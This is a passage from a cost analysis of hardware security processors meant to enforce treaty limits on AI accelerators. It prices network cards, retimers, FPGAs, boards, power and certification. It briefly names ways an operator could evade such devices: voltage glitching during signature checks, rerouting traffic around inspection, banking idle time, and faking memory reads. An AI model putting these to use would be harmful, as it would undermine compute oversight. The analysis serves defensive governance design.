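A DPU adds a complete computer to a network card. Nvidia's BlueField-4 combines a Grace CPU and a ConnectX-9 chip in one package, and adds 128 GB of memory, a 512 GB solid-state drive and a separate management processor. Chu and colleagues call the BlueField-4 expensive, and its price can be estimated from its parts. They assume that Nvidia pays $6.77 per gigabyte for this type of memory, or $867 for 128 GB. If the Grace die costs as much as one of Blackwell's two large dies, it adds about $435. Adding both to the $2,080 price of a ConnectX-8 gives about $3,400. Starting from the higher card price and allowing a 65% margin on the extra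 parts gives about $6,200. Neither figure includes the drive, and memory prices were rising when Chu and colleagues made their assumption.

### Price and power per 100 Gb/s

The table divides each price and power figure by the bandwidth that can pass through the device in one direction. For a PCIe switch, that is the bandwidth of half its lanes, because an inline device uses the other half to send the traffic on. No single part has both a published price and a published power figure, so the retimer and the switch each take two rows. A dash marks a missing figure.

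| Class | Product | One-way bandwidth | Power | Package or card | Price, source and date | $ per 100 Gb/s | W per 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe retimer | Aries, PCIe 5 x16 | 512 Gb/s | – | 22.8 × 8.9 mm | $73.63 each for 25, DigiKey, June 2026 | $14 | – |
| PCIe retimer | Aries 6, PCIe 6 x16 | 1,024 Gb/s | 11 W | – | – | – | 1.1 |
| PCIe switch | Microchip PM50100, 100 lanes | 1,600 Gb/s | – | 40 × 40 mm | $734 each for 100, Findchips, April 2026 | $46 | – |
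| PCIe switch | Broadcom PEX89104, 104 lanes | 1,664 Gb/s | 38 W | 42.5 × 42.5 mm | – | – | 2.3 |
| NIC | ConnectX-7 | 400 Gb/s | – | 68.9 × 167.7 mm | $1,823, SHI, July 2026 | $456 | – |
| SmartNIC | ConnectX-8 | 800 Gb/s | At least 24 W (estimate) | 68.5 × 168.4 mm | $2,080, Saitech, June 2026 | $260 | At least 3 (estimate) |
| DPU | BlueField-4 | 800 Gb/s | – | – | $3,400–6,200 (estimate) | $420–780 | – |

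The retimers and switches are bare chips, while the network products are finished cards with a board and connectors. This explains some of the jump from $46 to $260, but probably not most of it.

The ConnectX-8 costs 14% more than the ConnectX-7 at these prices and carries twice the traffic, so its price per bit is 43% lower. Doubling the cost of a 400 Gb/s security processor would therefore probably overstate the cost of an 800 Gb/s one, at least once the faster lanes are in volume production.

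### Lower bound and nearest match

The retimer's price is the best lower bound on the selling price of an inline device, because the device needs the same lanes plus its security functions. The bound doesn't apply to manufacturing cost, so a government that built its own chips and took no profit might get below $70 for a PCIe 5 link, though it would first have to pay for the design.

A retimer's price includes a share of its maker's design costs, but the $72 estimate for the security chip does not. Spreading the estimated $10–25 million of one-time silicon costs over 100,000 chips adds $100–250 to each, for a total of $172–322. The PCIe switch, at $235, is near the middle of that range. Over a million chips, the total would be $82–97, close to the retimer's price. For a medium-sized programme, the switch is therefore a better guide to the price of a PCIe device than the retimer.

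By the same comparison, the estimate for Blackwell's NVLink could be too low. It is $488 for 7,200 Gb/s each way, which is less than $7 per 100 Gb/s, half the retimer's price. At the retimer's price per bit, the chip would cost about $1,035, but faster lanes should cost less per bit, so the estimate may still be right. At the Aries 6's 1.1 watts per 100 Gb/s, just receiving and resending the traffic would take about 77 watts, or 6% of the GPU's 1,200 watts.

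The DPU is the closest match to an external security processor in function. It can interpret packets, hold keys and run rules, and its processor and memory are separate from the host's. But its price includes Nvidia's profit, as well as a server-class CPU and storage functions that a device for filtering and encryption doesn't need. Without the Grace CPU, memory and drive, a BlueField-4 is roughly a ConnectX-9, so the SmartNIC's $260 per 100 Gb/s is a better guide to the cost of such a device.

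Even that figure covers features a security processor could do without. Lenovo's guide lists two network protocols, management of up to 16 million communication channels, congestion control and hardware that speeds up group operations between GPUs. A device behind an existing network card could leave nearly all of this to the card. If Nvidia's gross margin on the ConnectX-8 is also 65%, the card costs $728 or less to make, including the board.

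A DPU may not have enough memory or storage, however, for the more ambitious flexHEG functions. The three-second delay for outside data could take 300 GB of memory, but the BlueField-4 has only 128 GB, which holds less than 1.3 seconds of traffic at full speed. At 10 kernels per second, its drive could store more than a year of the kernel logs that Petrie and Aarne describe, but only about six days at 1,000 per second. A DPU's price could therefore be too high or too low an estimate, depending on which functions a treaty requires.

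None of these prices includes the cost of making a device that outsiders can trust. The DPU's silicon and much of its code are proprietary, so outsiders would find it hard to audit. Petrie and Aarne also point out that devices with secure boot can still be vulnerable to physical attack. For example, an attacker can make a chip accept unauthorised code by disturbing its supply voltage while it checks the firmware's signature. Ordinary buyers of network cards have little reason to do this, but an operator trying to evade a treaty might.

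For an 800 Gb/s link, these comparisons suggest that a security processor in volume production would probably cost about $370–2,080. The lower figure is based on the PCIe switch's price per bit, and the upper one is the price of the ConnectX-8. Even the upper figure is only about a quarter of the $8,000 that two mid-range FPGAs would cost. For a 400 Gb/s link, the $4,000 FPGA alone costs more than twice as much as a finished ConnectX-7. High-end FPGAs are still useful for pilots and where reconfigurable logic is worth the premium, but network cards provide the same bandwidth for much less.

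### Turning the network card into the security processor

The last two comparisons suggest that it would be cheaper to use the network card itself as the security processor. Petrie and Aarne consider this a promising way to add an interlock to accelerators that third parties didn't design. The card sits on the path between accelerators in different servers and often already has fast encryption. It can also read an accelerator's memory directly, so it could check stored data as well as passing traffic. However, Nvidia's protected computing mode currently blocks other companies' devices from that memory, so Nvidia might have to change that mode.

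Their model is Amazon's Nitro system. Amazon Web Services rents out virtual machines, which are software computers that share a physical server. It moves security-sensitive work from the server to a Nitro Card, which is also the network card, creating a hardware boundary between customers. Nitro is strong evidence that a cloud company can put its own security hardware on the network path of its servers. It is weaker evidence that such hardware would work for a treaty, because Amazon designs the cards, owns the servers and sets the rules, while a treaty's security processor has to constrain the server's owner.

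There are three ways to adapt a card. Operators could install new firmware on the cards they already have, which adds nothing to the bill of materials. But the manufacturer has to sign the firmware, and outsiders would find it hard to verify that a proprietary chip runs it as intended. A manufacturer could instead add an open security block to its next chip for a few dollars of silicon, as estimated earlier. Or a new supplier could build a replacement card, which would avoid relying on the existing manufacturer but would have to match the ConnectX's network functions as well as add security.

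*FlexDriver* describes a compromise between a new card and an add-on device. Eran and colleagues used an Nvidia card that combines an FPGA with an ordinary network chip, and let the FPGA control the network chip directly over PCIe so that it could use the chip's built-in functions instead of reproducing them. This took about 62,000 lookup tables, compared with 232,000 for NICA, an earlier design that put the FPGA between the card and the network. All three test applications ran at the card's full 25 Gb/s, including one that checked cryptographic tokens on incoming messages.

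The arrangement also lets the FPGA inspect encrypted traffic without keys of its own. An FPGA on the network side of the card would need keys to read incoming packets, because it receives them before the network chip has decrypted them. In *FlexDriver*, the network chip can decrypt a packet first, pass it to the FPGA for inspection, and then continue processing it.

As a security processor, though, it has a serious weakness. The network chip controls which packets go through the FPGA, and software on the host CPU configures that chip, so an operator who controls the software could route traffic around the inspection. A secure version would have to lock the configuration or put it under the security processor's control, and would still depend on a proprietary chip following that configuration.

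Nvidia's newest racks also limit which cards a third party can replace. According to Chu and colleagues, customers of the Vera Rubin NVL72 can substitute their own modules for the BlueField-4, the power delivery and the management hardware, as long as these fit Nvidia's dimensions. That list does not include the ConnectX-9 cards on the scale-out network, although Amazon has a version of the rack with its own Nitro network cards. Other buyers could most easily add a security processor by replacing the BlueField-4. The processor would then have access to traffic between the servers and the outside world, but not to traffic between accelerators on the scale-out network.

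It might still control those exchanges indirectly. The BlueField-4 can manage all eight ConnectX-9 cards in its tray, which takes that job away from the host CPU. A security processor in the same slot could perhaps set the rules for the ConnectX-9 cards without handling their traffic, and would then cost much less than eight full-speed devices. But inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's cards to apply the rules, and Nvidia would have to open the management interface.

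An adapted card on the scale-out network also leaves NVLink unguarded. The 72 GPUs in a rack can exchange data over NVLink without passing it through a network card, so the card can only guard the rack as a whole. That may be enough to limit training runs across thousands of racks, but not to monitor what a single rack does on its own.

### Full price and added cost

The added cost of a network card adapted for security depends on whether the operator had to buy a card anyway. Suppose an ordinary card costs $2,080 and an adapted one costs 20% more (a premium invented for illustration), or $2,496. An operator building a new cluster needs network cards regardless, so security adds only $416 per card. In a cluster already in use, the adapted card replaces a working one, so the added cost is the full $2,496, six times as much, plus installation and minus whatever the old card sells for.

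A separate security processor behind an existing card adds its full price in both new and existing clusters. In a new cluster, it would have to sell for less than $416 to compete with the adapted card, but in an existing one it could be the cheaper option at any price under about $2,500. This favours adapted cards for future data centres and separate devices for retrofits, provided that manufacturers cooperate.

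The premium could also be much larger than 20%. A cloud company that buys ordinary cards at half the reseller's price would pay $1,040 for each, but a new supplier of security cards might not offer the same discount. If the adapted card still cost $2,496, the added cost would be $1,456. Rubin's NVL72 has two network cards per GPU, which doubles these amounts per accelerator.

The largest cloud companies would face a further cost because they have their own hardware and protocols for managing and encrypting their networks. Petrie and Aarne judge that replacing these with a flexHEG version would probably be possible but costly. Chu and colleagues expect most of these companies to leave out the BlueField-4, partly because of its price, and use their own DPUs or a plain ConnectX-9. Large buyers are evidently willing to redesign a module to avoid an expensive general-purpose processor. They seem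 to object to the price rather than to separate processors, since many of them replace the BlueField-4 with another DPU.

Retimers offer a similar saving on the host link. Patel and Ontiveros report that every accelerator card includes a retimer, and servers often contain more. If a security chip replaced the retimer in a new server, the buyer would save about $70, which is most of the $82–97 estimated cost of a security chip made in volumes of a million. Astera designs its latest retimer so that a redriver can replace it without changes to the board, but a security chip would probably need a new board because it would need more power and a connection for its keys and rules.

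### A retimer that copies traffic

Cankaya suggests tapping each copper link by inserting a retimer and copying the data after the retimer has recovered it. This would avoid the need to build an FPGA that can receive such fast and heavily degraded signals. Standard retimers don't expose the recovered data, so the manufacturer would have to add an output. Cankaya expects any tap on copper links to be costly and complex, and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

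Blackwell's NVLink needs retimers for 224 Gb/s-class lanes, which carry about 200 Gb/s of data. In April 2026, Cankaya expected one such part, Credo's Blue Heron, to enter production in the third quarter of that year. Shipments of the standard version would show that the receiver circuits work at this speed, but a tap would still need a version with the extra output.

At the Aries' price per bit, retimers for one Blackwell GPU's NVLink would cost about $1,035. This excludes the hardware that processes the copied data, which could easily cost more. Copying all traffic in both directions would produce 14,400 Gb/s, enough to fill 72 output lanes. Copying 1% of it would produce only 144 Gb/s, which fits on one lane and which a mid-range FPGA could handle. Sampling would make the tap far cheaper, but the operator must not be able to predict which data it will copy.

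Current retimers add a 60-nanosecond delay, which Cankaya expects to be longer at 224 Gb/s. Data sent between GPUs passes through two NVLink connections, one into the switch and one out, so the total delay is at least 120 nanoseconds each way. Copying the traffic inside the NVLink switch would add no delay and very little chip area, but only Nvidia could make that change.

Rubin is a harder case because, as Chu and colleagues explain, its NVLink sends signals in both directions over the same pair of wires at once. Each end has to subtract its own outgoing signal from what it receives, and a small timing error can break the link. An ordinary 224 Gb/s retimer is designed for one signal per pair, so neither it nor an external security processor with ordinary lanes would work there. Either device would need a version of Nvidia's own link circuits.

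## Board area, power supply and cooling

The parts around the chip would cost roughly $950 for an FPGA-based security processor and $120 for one with a custom PCIe 5 chip. They make up about a fifth of the FPGA device's bill of materials and more than 60% of the custom-chip device's. Each watt costs about $16 over five years in electricity and data-centre construction, and considerably more at a site with no spare power.

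### What surrounds the chip

*ATLAS FELIX Phase-II Upgrade* (Gottardo, Tang and Xu, 2025) lists all the parts of the FLX-182, a prototype FPGA card for the ATLAS particle detector at CERN. The card receives data over 24 optical links at up to 25 Gb/s each, or 600 Gb/s in total, and sends it to a server over PCIe 4. A security processor on a 400 Gb/s network link would need similar hardware.

The list has about 1,900 parts, nearly 1,700 of them capacitors and resistors. The parts sit on a 24-layer circuit board measuring 111 by 312 mm. Ten layers carry signals, three distribute power, and the other 11 are grounded copper that shields the signals from each other. At 2.9 mm, the board is too thick for a PCIe slot, so the manufacturer has to mill its edge down to 1.57 mm.

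The power supply is complicated because the FPGA's core needs 44 amps at 0.8 volts, while other components need anything from 0.6 to 3.8 volts. Eight regulator modules convert the server's 12 volts to these levels. The SerDes lanes start to make errors if their supply fluctuates by 10 millivolts or more. Two clock chips and about ten oscillators provide the timing signals, and a pair of flash chips can store the FPGA's configuration. A socket takes up to 16 GB of DDR4 memory.

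Gottardo and colleagues give no prices, so every figure in the table below except the chip prices is an assumption for a production run of around 10,000 units. The first device is a card like the FLX-182, but with Cankaya's $4,000 FPGA and without the optical modules or detector-specific parts. The second is a board of about 40 cm² for the $72 custom PCIe chip. The table uses a memory price of about $21 per gigabyte.

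| Item | FPGA card | Share | Custom PCIe device | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security chip | $4,000 | 81% | $72 | 38% |
| Circuit board | $200 | 4% | $25 | 13% |
| Voltage regulators | $120 | 2% | $10 | 5% |
| Clocks | $40 | 1% | $5 | 3% |
| Memory (16 GB or 1 GB) | $340 | 7% | $20 | 10% |
| Flash | $30 | 1% | $5 | 3% |
| Connectors and small parts | $70 | 1% | $25 | 13% |
| Heat sink | $30 | 1% | $5 | 3% |
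| Assembly and test | $120 | 2% | $25 | 13% |
| Total | $4,950 | | $192 | |

Any of these assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two. If all the non-chip costs doubled, the FPGA card would cost 19% more and the custom device 63% more. The estimates for the FPGA card are more likely too high than too low. The parts around its chip, excluding memory, cost $610, while an entire ConnectX-8 network card probably costs Nvidia $728 or less to make, although Nvidia builds far more than 10,000 of them.

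### Memory prices in 2026

Memory is the most expensive item around the FPGA, mainly because its price has risen. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the average US retail price of a 32 GB kit of DDR5, the current standard, at about $675, or the $21 per gigabyte used above. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. If this card's memory followed the average, its 16 GB would have cost about $75 a year earlier, and the increase has added about 6% to the card's total cost.

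Large buyers pay less than retail. Chu and colleagues assumed that Nvidia pays $6.77 per gigabyte. At that rate, 16 GB would cost $108, about a third of the retail price.

Choosing an older type of memory might not save much. The FLX-182 uses DDR4, and Han (2026) reports in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* that older chips are becoming more expensive too. Waiting is unlikely to help either. The market researcher TrendForce expects smaller increases in each quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), but these would still add 8–31% over the year and bring the cost of the card's memory to $370–450.

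A small buyer might also struggle to get memory at all. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters.

A device that only filters and encrypts doesn't need most of this memory. But delaying outside data by three seconds could require 300 GB, which would cost about $6,300 at the retail price, more than the whole FPGA card.

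Higher memory prices also raise the price of the cluster that the security processor protects. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory and flash will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Higher memory prices could therefore make the security processor more expensive without increasing its share of the cluster's total price.

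### Where the board could go

The table compares five places to put a security processor. The areas and power limits are approximate and based on common industry formats, and a particular server may allow less. The server management module, or DC-SCM, is a small plug-in board with the controller that starts, monitors and updates the server.

| Place | Area | Power limit | Cooling | Accelerator traffic that passes through |
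|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldered on the accelerator board | Whatever the maker can spare, perhaps 10–20 cm² | Set by the board's own supply | Can share the accelerator's heat sink or cold plate | All traffic on any link routed through it |
| PCIe card | Up to 346 cm² | 25–75 W from the slot, plus 150 W from an extra cable | Server fans, or a custom cold plate | None, unless the accelerator connects through the card |
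| Network card slot | About 90–115 cm² | About 25–80 W | Server fans or a cold plate | All scale-out traffic, but no NVLink traffic |
| Spare drive slot in an NVL72 tray | About 40 cm² | About 25 W | Limited airflow or a drive cold plate | None |
| Management module (DC-SCM) | About 100 cm² | Tens of watts at most | Limited airflow | None |

A soldered chip is the only option in the table that could guard NVLink. It also needs the least extra hardware, because it can share the accelerator's board, power supply and cooling. But only the accelerator's maker can add it, and Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years.

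A full-length PCIe card is the only other place with room for something like the FLX-182, which is also two slots wide. But an ordinary card sits at the end of its own link, so traffic between the CPU and an accelerator in another slot doesn't pass through it. To act as an interlock on the host link, the card would need a second connector for the accelerator to plug into, and few servers have space for that.

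The network card slot has about a third of the area of a full-length card. That is enough for a custom chip, and an existing ConnectX card fits 800 Gb/s of networking in that space. An FPGA card would have to omit many of the FLX-182's parts to fit, and might exceed the power limit.

Petrie and Aarne note that NVL72 trays have eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty. With four GPUs per tray, that is at most two slots per GPU. A device in one of these slots could read an accelerator's memory if Nvidia allowed it, but it couldn't encrypt or block the accelerator's traffic. Drives typically use four PCIe lanes, which carry about 16 GB/s each way on PCIe 5, but checking the work of one Blackwell multiprocessor at full speed takes up to 42 GB/s. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a sophisticated operator may be able to fake what the device reads, because the data passes through several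 other components first.

They also suggest replacing the existing management module. It handles no accelerator data, so it can't count or inspect what the accelerators exchange. It can usually restart the server, cut its power and control firmware updates, which would be enough to enforce a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. One module also serves a whole server or tray, so its cost is shared among several accelerators.

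Cooling also limits the choice. A passive heat sink is enough for the FLX-182 if the server blows air over it at about 2.3 metres per second. In a simulation, the FPGA reached 54 °C while drawing 70 watts. In a real server with the server fans at full speed, it stayed at 45 °C, three degrees hotter than with its own fan. Leaving out the FPGA's fan also means one less part to wear out. The maker of one fan that CERN tried expects 10% to fail within eight years at 40 °C, or within 4.6 years at 60 °C.

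These results don't apply to a liquid-cooled rack with little airflow, or to a board sealed in a tamper-protected enclosure. There the chip must pass its heat to a cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it. A separate cold plate with leak-proof connectors could plausibly cost $50–150, several times as much as the heat sink in the table. Extending the accelerator's cold plate to cover the chip would be cheaper but would require the accelerator maker's help. A 10-watt chip adds less than 1% to the heat of a 1,200-watt Blackwell GPU.

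### When the board needs retimers

A PCIe 5 signal may lose no more than 36 decibels. Every connector, centimetre of copper and via (a plated hole that carries a signal between layers of a board) uses up part of that allowance, so designers have to be careful. Under CERN's design rules for the FLX-182, for example, a 25 Gb/s signal may pass through no more than two vias, its trace should be shorter than 25.4 cm, and the manufacturer must drill away any unused section of via longer than 0.25 mm. The rules also ban test points, where an engineer could attach a probe, on the fast lines.

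The card's PCIe lanes connect directly to the FPGA without a retimer, but they run at half the speed of PCIe 5 lanes, which lose more signal over the same distance.

For example, suppose the link between a CPU and an accelerator loses 30 decibels, which is within the limit. A board is then added that passes the signal through, perhaps to split off a copy or to keep the link running if the security processor fails. With invented but realistic losses of 1.5 decibels at each of two connectors and 0.4 decibels per centimetre over 10 centimetres of trace, the board adds 7 decibels. The total of 37 decibels exceeds the limit, so the link needs a retimer even though the board does not process the signal.

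An interlock avoids this problem if it sits on the original path. Like a retimer, it sends out a fresh signal, so each half of the link gets its own 36-decibel limit. But if the only free space is elsewhere in the server, cables have to carry the signal there and back, and either half of the detour could exceed that limit.

Putting a retimer on each side of the device would add about $140 at the price of a PCIe 5 Aries. If each retimer drew 11 watts, like the newer Aries 6, the pair would use about twice as much power as a 10-watt security chip. A board placed where it needs both retimers could therefore nearly double the price of the custom PCIe device and triple its power use.

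### From watts to dollars

Components on the FLX-182 need up to 80.7 watts, and the card draws 96.6 watts to supply them, mostly because the regulators lose some power as heat. About 20 watts of the load goes to the optical modules. Without them, the card would draw about 74 watts, so 75 watts is a reasonable planning figure for an FPGA card. For the custom PCIe device, a reasonable figure is 10 watts, which is about what a retimer with the same number of lanes draws.

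At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, with 20% added for cooling and other overhead, five years of electricity for the FPGA card costs:

75 W × 8,760 hours × 5 × 1.2 × $0.08 ÷ 1,000 = $315

The 10-watt device costs $42. Published inputs give similar results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) uses an average overhead of 10% for AI data centres in 2025, which lowers the card's cost from $315 to $289. Epoch AI uses a 14% overhead and an electricity price of $0.0834 per kilowatt-hour, which gives $312. Epoch AI also assumes that servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, which would cut the card's cost to $222. However, a security processor's power use probably varies less than an accelerator's, because SerDes lanes keep transmitting when there is no data to send.

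The electricity bill could still be lower, because it depends on actual use, whereas the power supply and data centre have to allow for the maximum. CERN's engineers considered cases in which the FPGA alone draws 56–85 watts, but their design software estimated 29–35 watts for the configurations they built.

The device also uses some of the data centre's power and cooling capacity. Pilz and colleagues cite a construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt, or $11.70 per watt, from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield. At that rate, the 75-watt card accounts for about $880 of the data centre's construction cost and the 10-watt device for $117.

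Pilz and colleagues use this figure for the data centre only and estimate the cost of chips, servers and networking separately, so adding it to the hardware cost doesn't count anything twice. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* summarises a newer edition of the same consultancy's guide, which excludes chips and attributes 21% of the cost of a new site to power infrastructure, 17% to the building's shell and groundwork, 16% to contingencies and 7% to land. The total now ranges from $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, depending on the location.

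Construction costs have risen 21% since late 2024. If the $11.7 million dates from then, it is equivalent to about $14.2 million now, and the card's share is $1,060. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) supports the higher figure, estimating that everything except IT hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $1,050 for 75 watts.

Epoch AI's figure is explicitly per watt of server power, but it is unclear whether the $11.7 million refers to the power of the IT equipment or of the whole site. If it refers to the whole site, the card also needs a share of the power used for cooling. Epoch AI puts that overhead at 40% at peak load, which would raise the $880 to about $1,230.

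However, a building outlasts the hardware in it. Epoch AI counts 13% of a facility's cost for each year of its lifetime, including the cost of capital. At that rate, five years' use of $880 of construction would cost about $570, and the rest would be charged to later equipment.

| Cost over five years | 75 W FPGA card | 10 W custom device |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $315 | $42 |
| Construction at $11.7 million per MW | $880 | $117 |
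| Electricity and construction | $1,190 | $159 |
| Construction at $8.9–23.3 million per MW | $670–1,750 | $89–233 |
| Construction at $11.7 million per MW, charged for five years only | $570 | $76 |

The third row works out to about $16 per watt. At that rate, power for the custom device costs more than twice as much as the chip and nearly as much as the whole bill of materials. If the Blackwell NVLink chip draws 77 watts just to receive and resend the traffic, its power costs about $1,220, compared with an estimated selling price of $488.

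Board and power costs also make an ASIC worthwhile at lower volumes. In the high estimate for the PCIe device, the crossover volume was 6,400 units when only the chips were counted. When boards, electricity and construction are included, each FPGA card costs about $6,140 and each ASIC device about $350, and the crossover volume falls to about 4,300 units.

### When a site has no power to spare

In many data centres, the grid connection or cooling system sets a fixed limit on power use. In these data centres, any power used by a security processor is unavailable to accelerators.

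A 1,200-watt Blackwell GPU needs about 2,090 watts of IT power when Epoch AI's overheads for other server parts and networking are included. If each GPU had its own 75-watt security processor, a site with enough power for 10,000 GPUs would have to run about 350 fewer, or 3.5%. With 10-watt processors, it would lose about 50. The capacity lost to 75-watt processors could therefore by itself exceed the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable.

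This cost depends on whether the owner has already bought the servers. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running an AI data centre, including servers, costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year, or $8.50 per watt. If computation is worth only what it costs to provide, an existing site that has to reduce power to its servers loses $8.50 a year for each watt diverted. Over five years, that is about $3,190 for the 75-watt card and $425 for the 10-watt device. These amounts replace the electricity and construction costs in the table, because the $8.50 already includes both.

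At a new site, the owner can buy fewer servers from the start and loses only the profit that the omitted servers would have earned, in addition to the electricity and construction costs. If computation sells for 50% more than it costs to provide, the lost profit is about $1,590 for the 75-watt card and $210 for the 10-watt device.

Operators can reduce these losses by running every GPU slightly slower instead of switching some off. Chips are less power-efficient near their top speed, so a GPU given 3.5% less power usually loses less than 3.5% of its performance. Even so, an owner whose existing site is full could pay up to about $2,760 more for a 10-watt security processor than for a 75-watt one and still break even.

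## Engineering, verification and certification

The engineers who design, program and check a security processor would probably cost $15–45 million for a first version that only filters and encrypts traffic, and about $7 million a year after that. Over five years, this comes to $50–80 per accelerator if the programme covers a million accelerators. If it covers 10,000, the figure is $5,000–8,000, which is more than all the parts of an FPGA card cost. These totals are based largely on assumed staffing levels, since nobody has built such a device.

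### Work that both chip routes need

An FPGA and an ASIC need much the same logic and firmware. The link logic must negotiate a speed with the chip at each end, recover the data, apply the rules and forward the traffic in order. It must also handle damaged packets and sudden resets. Licensed controllers do part of this, but engineers still have to test the device with every model of CPU, accelerator or switch it will connect to.

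Key handling takes less code, but a fatal mistake is easier to make. Petrie and Aarne warn that if AES-GCM reuses a counter value with the same key, an attacker may be able to work out the key, so the firmware has to prevent repeats even after a crash or power cut. The simplest rule is to throw the key away at every restart, but then every partner needs the new key before work can resume. Because all of a processor's partners hold the same session key, an attacker who breaks into one of them can read that processor's traffic and forge more of it. Occasional signatures over past traffic would expose forgeries if the firmware can tell a forged packet from a lost one.

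When the device starts, a small permanent program checks the firmware's signature before running it. The program also rejects any firmware whose version number is below a minimum stored in secure memory, so that an operator can't reinstall a version with a known flaw. It can repeat the signature check several times and compare the results to resist an attacker who disturbs the supply voltage during the check.

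Updates need a more elaborate version of the same check. Petrie and colleagues propose that the device accept new firmware only if a set number of authorised parties have signed it, and that it block the accelerator if the operator doesn't install an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. The device needs a trustworthy clock to enforce these intervals. If it counted its own working cycles instead, an operator could leave an accelerator idle and secretly save up the permitted time. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a permanent fallback version of the firmware with minimal rules, to protect owners from increasingly strict rules in later updates. But if the fallback version has a security flaw, nobody can fix it without the owners' cooperation.

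The remaining work is specific to each server. Host drivers have to deliver licences, collect logs and report faults, and the server's firmware has to start the security processor before the accelerator. A server maker would also want evidence that the new device doesn't cause crashes.

### The flexHEG roadmap in dollars

Petrie and Aarne's 2025 roadmap puts the cost of a working flexHEG system at $10–100 million and estimates the labour for most of its parts, but doesn't give a cost per person-year. The table assumes $300,000, which covers an engineer's salary, benefits, office and ordinary software.

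| Roadmap item | Person-years | Cost at $300,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Assess existing network cards | 2–4 | $0.6–1.2 million |
| Design the processor block | 10–40 | $3–12 million |
| Describe workloads and check the descriptions | About 24 | $7.2 million |
| Check automatically whether workloads follow the rules | 14 or more | $4.2 million or more |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | $0.6–3 million |
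| Total | 52–92 or more | $15.6–27.6 million or more |

The total would be $10–18 million at $200,000 per person-year and $26–46 million at $500,000. The labour therefore fits easily within $100 million, but not within $10 million, which would pay for only 33 person-years at the table's rate.

The third and fourth items make up 41–73% of the labour, and a device that only filters and encrypts needs neither. About 20 person-years of the third item would go on a language for describing what each accelerator computes and moves, plus methods for checking those descriptions. The other four would go on a tool that translates the accelerator's programs into this language. Petrie and Aarne allow four person-years for automated checks of simple rules, such as a limit on total computation, and ten or more for harder checks, such as detecting whether a developer is using reinforcement learning.

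Petrie and Aarne's roadmap also calls for manufacturing and testing the processor block, but doesn't price this work separately. The silicon alone for a PCIe 5 chip would cost an estimated $10–25 million. With labour, the total would be $26–53 million. For the NVLink chip, the total would be $59–131 million, which could exceed the whole budget. The CST, which advises the British government on science, estimates that designing a leading-edge chip costs $50–100 million, so the roadmap's budget suits a small chip in an older process much better than a fast one.

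There is also no person-year estimate for combining the parts into a system that runs real workloads, although Petrie and Aarne call the ease of integration their main uncertainty. They thought deployment was possible in two to four years if integration went smoothly. Their goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 now looks unrealistic. According to AIGI's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, the Oxford group of that name expected to release its first design profile for such hardware only in late 2026, and proof-of-concept systems after that.

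### Open security chips and a proved kernel

Petrie and Aarne suggest OpenTitan, an open-source design for a chip that stores keys and checks a computer's firmware as it starts, as a possible foundation for the processor block. Google announced the project with several partners in 2019, and production chips followed in 2025. If an average of 20 engineers (an invented number) worked on it for five years, the project took 100 person-years, or $30 million. The roadmap's estimate of 10–40 person-years is therefore more plausible for a team that reuses OpenTitan than for one that starts from scratch.

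Caliptra is a smaller open design that chipmakers build into their own products. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced it in 2022, and version 1.0 took until 2024. Both projects offer tested, public designs for secure start-up and keys, which could save the developers of a security processor years of work. But neither handles traffic on a fast link, so the developers would still have to create the link logic and most of the rules.

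Formal verification offers stronger assurance than testing because engineers prove that the code always matches a mathematical description of what it should do. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, whose developers completed the main proof in 2009. The verification took about 20 person-years, 11 for the proof itself and the rest for tools and methods that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only about two person-years.

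At $300,000 per person-year, the 11 person-years would cost $3.3 million, or about $380 per line. If the effort grew in proportion to the code, a security processor with 20,000 lines of critical firmware would need about 25 person-years, or $7.6 million. A buyer could then be nearly certain that the firmware contains no mistakes of the kinds the description covers. But the original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, compiler and start-up code were correct, and those are obvious places for a rival state to hide a backdoor. Changing the firmware also requires redoing part of the proof.

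### What a commercial certificate costs

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for products that encrypt data, with security levels from 1 to 4. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the laboratory's report. In 2026, NIST charges $16,000 for a new product at Level 1 and $19,000 at Level 4, plus $5,500 to assess its source of random numbers. Surcharges for complicated cases could raise the Level 4 total to $30,000.

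Laboratories and consultants charge much more. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* says the whole process can easily cost over $200,000 and take 18–30 months. A cost of $200,000 is only $20 per accelerator in a programme of 10,000 and 20 cents in a programme of a million.

Delay matters more than the fee, but it has shrunk. ABI Research describes a wait of almost two years before NIST's review begins. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed only 13 products waiting for review, eight of which had entered that state during November. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, the first version of a set of encryption functions for the Go programming language waited 200 days in 2025, while the next version waited 69 days in 2026. The first version got its certificate after about 11 months of waiting and review, close to the year that Lawlor (2025) considers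 typical for Level 1. Testing takes only two to four months of that year.

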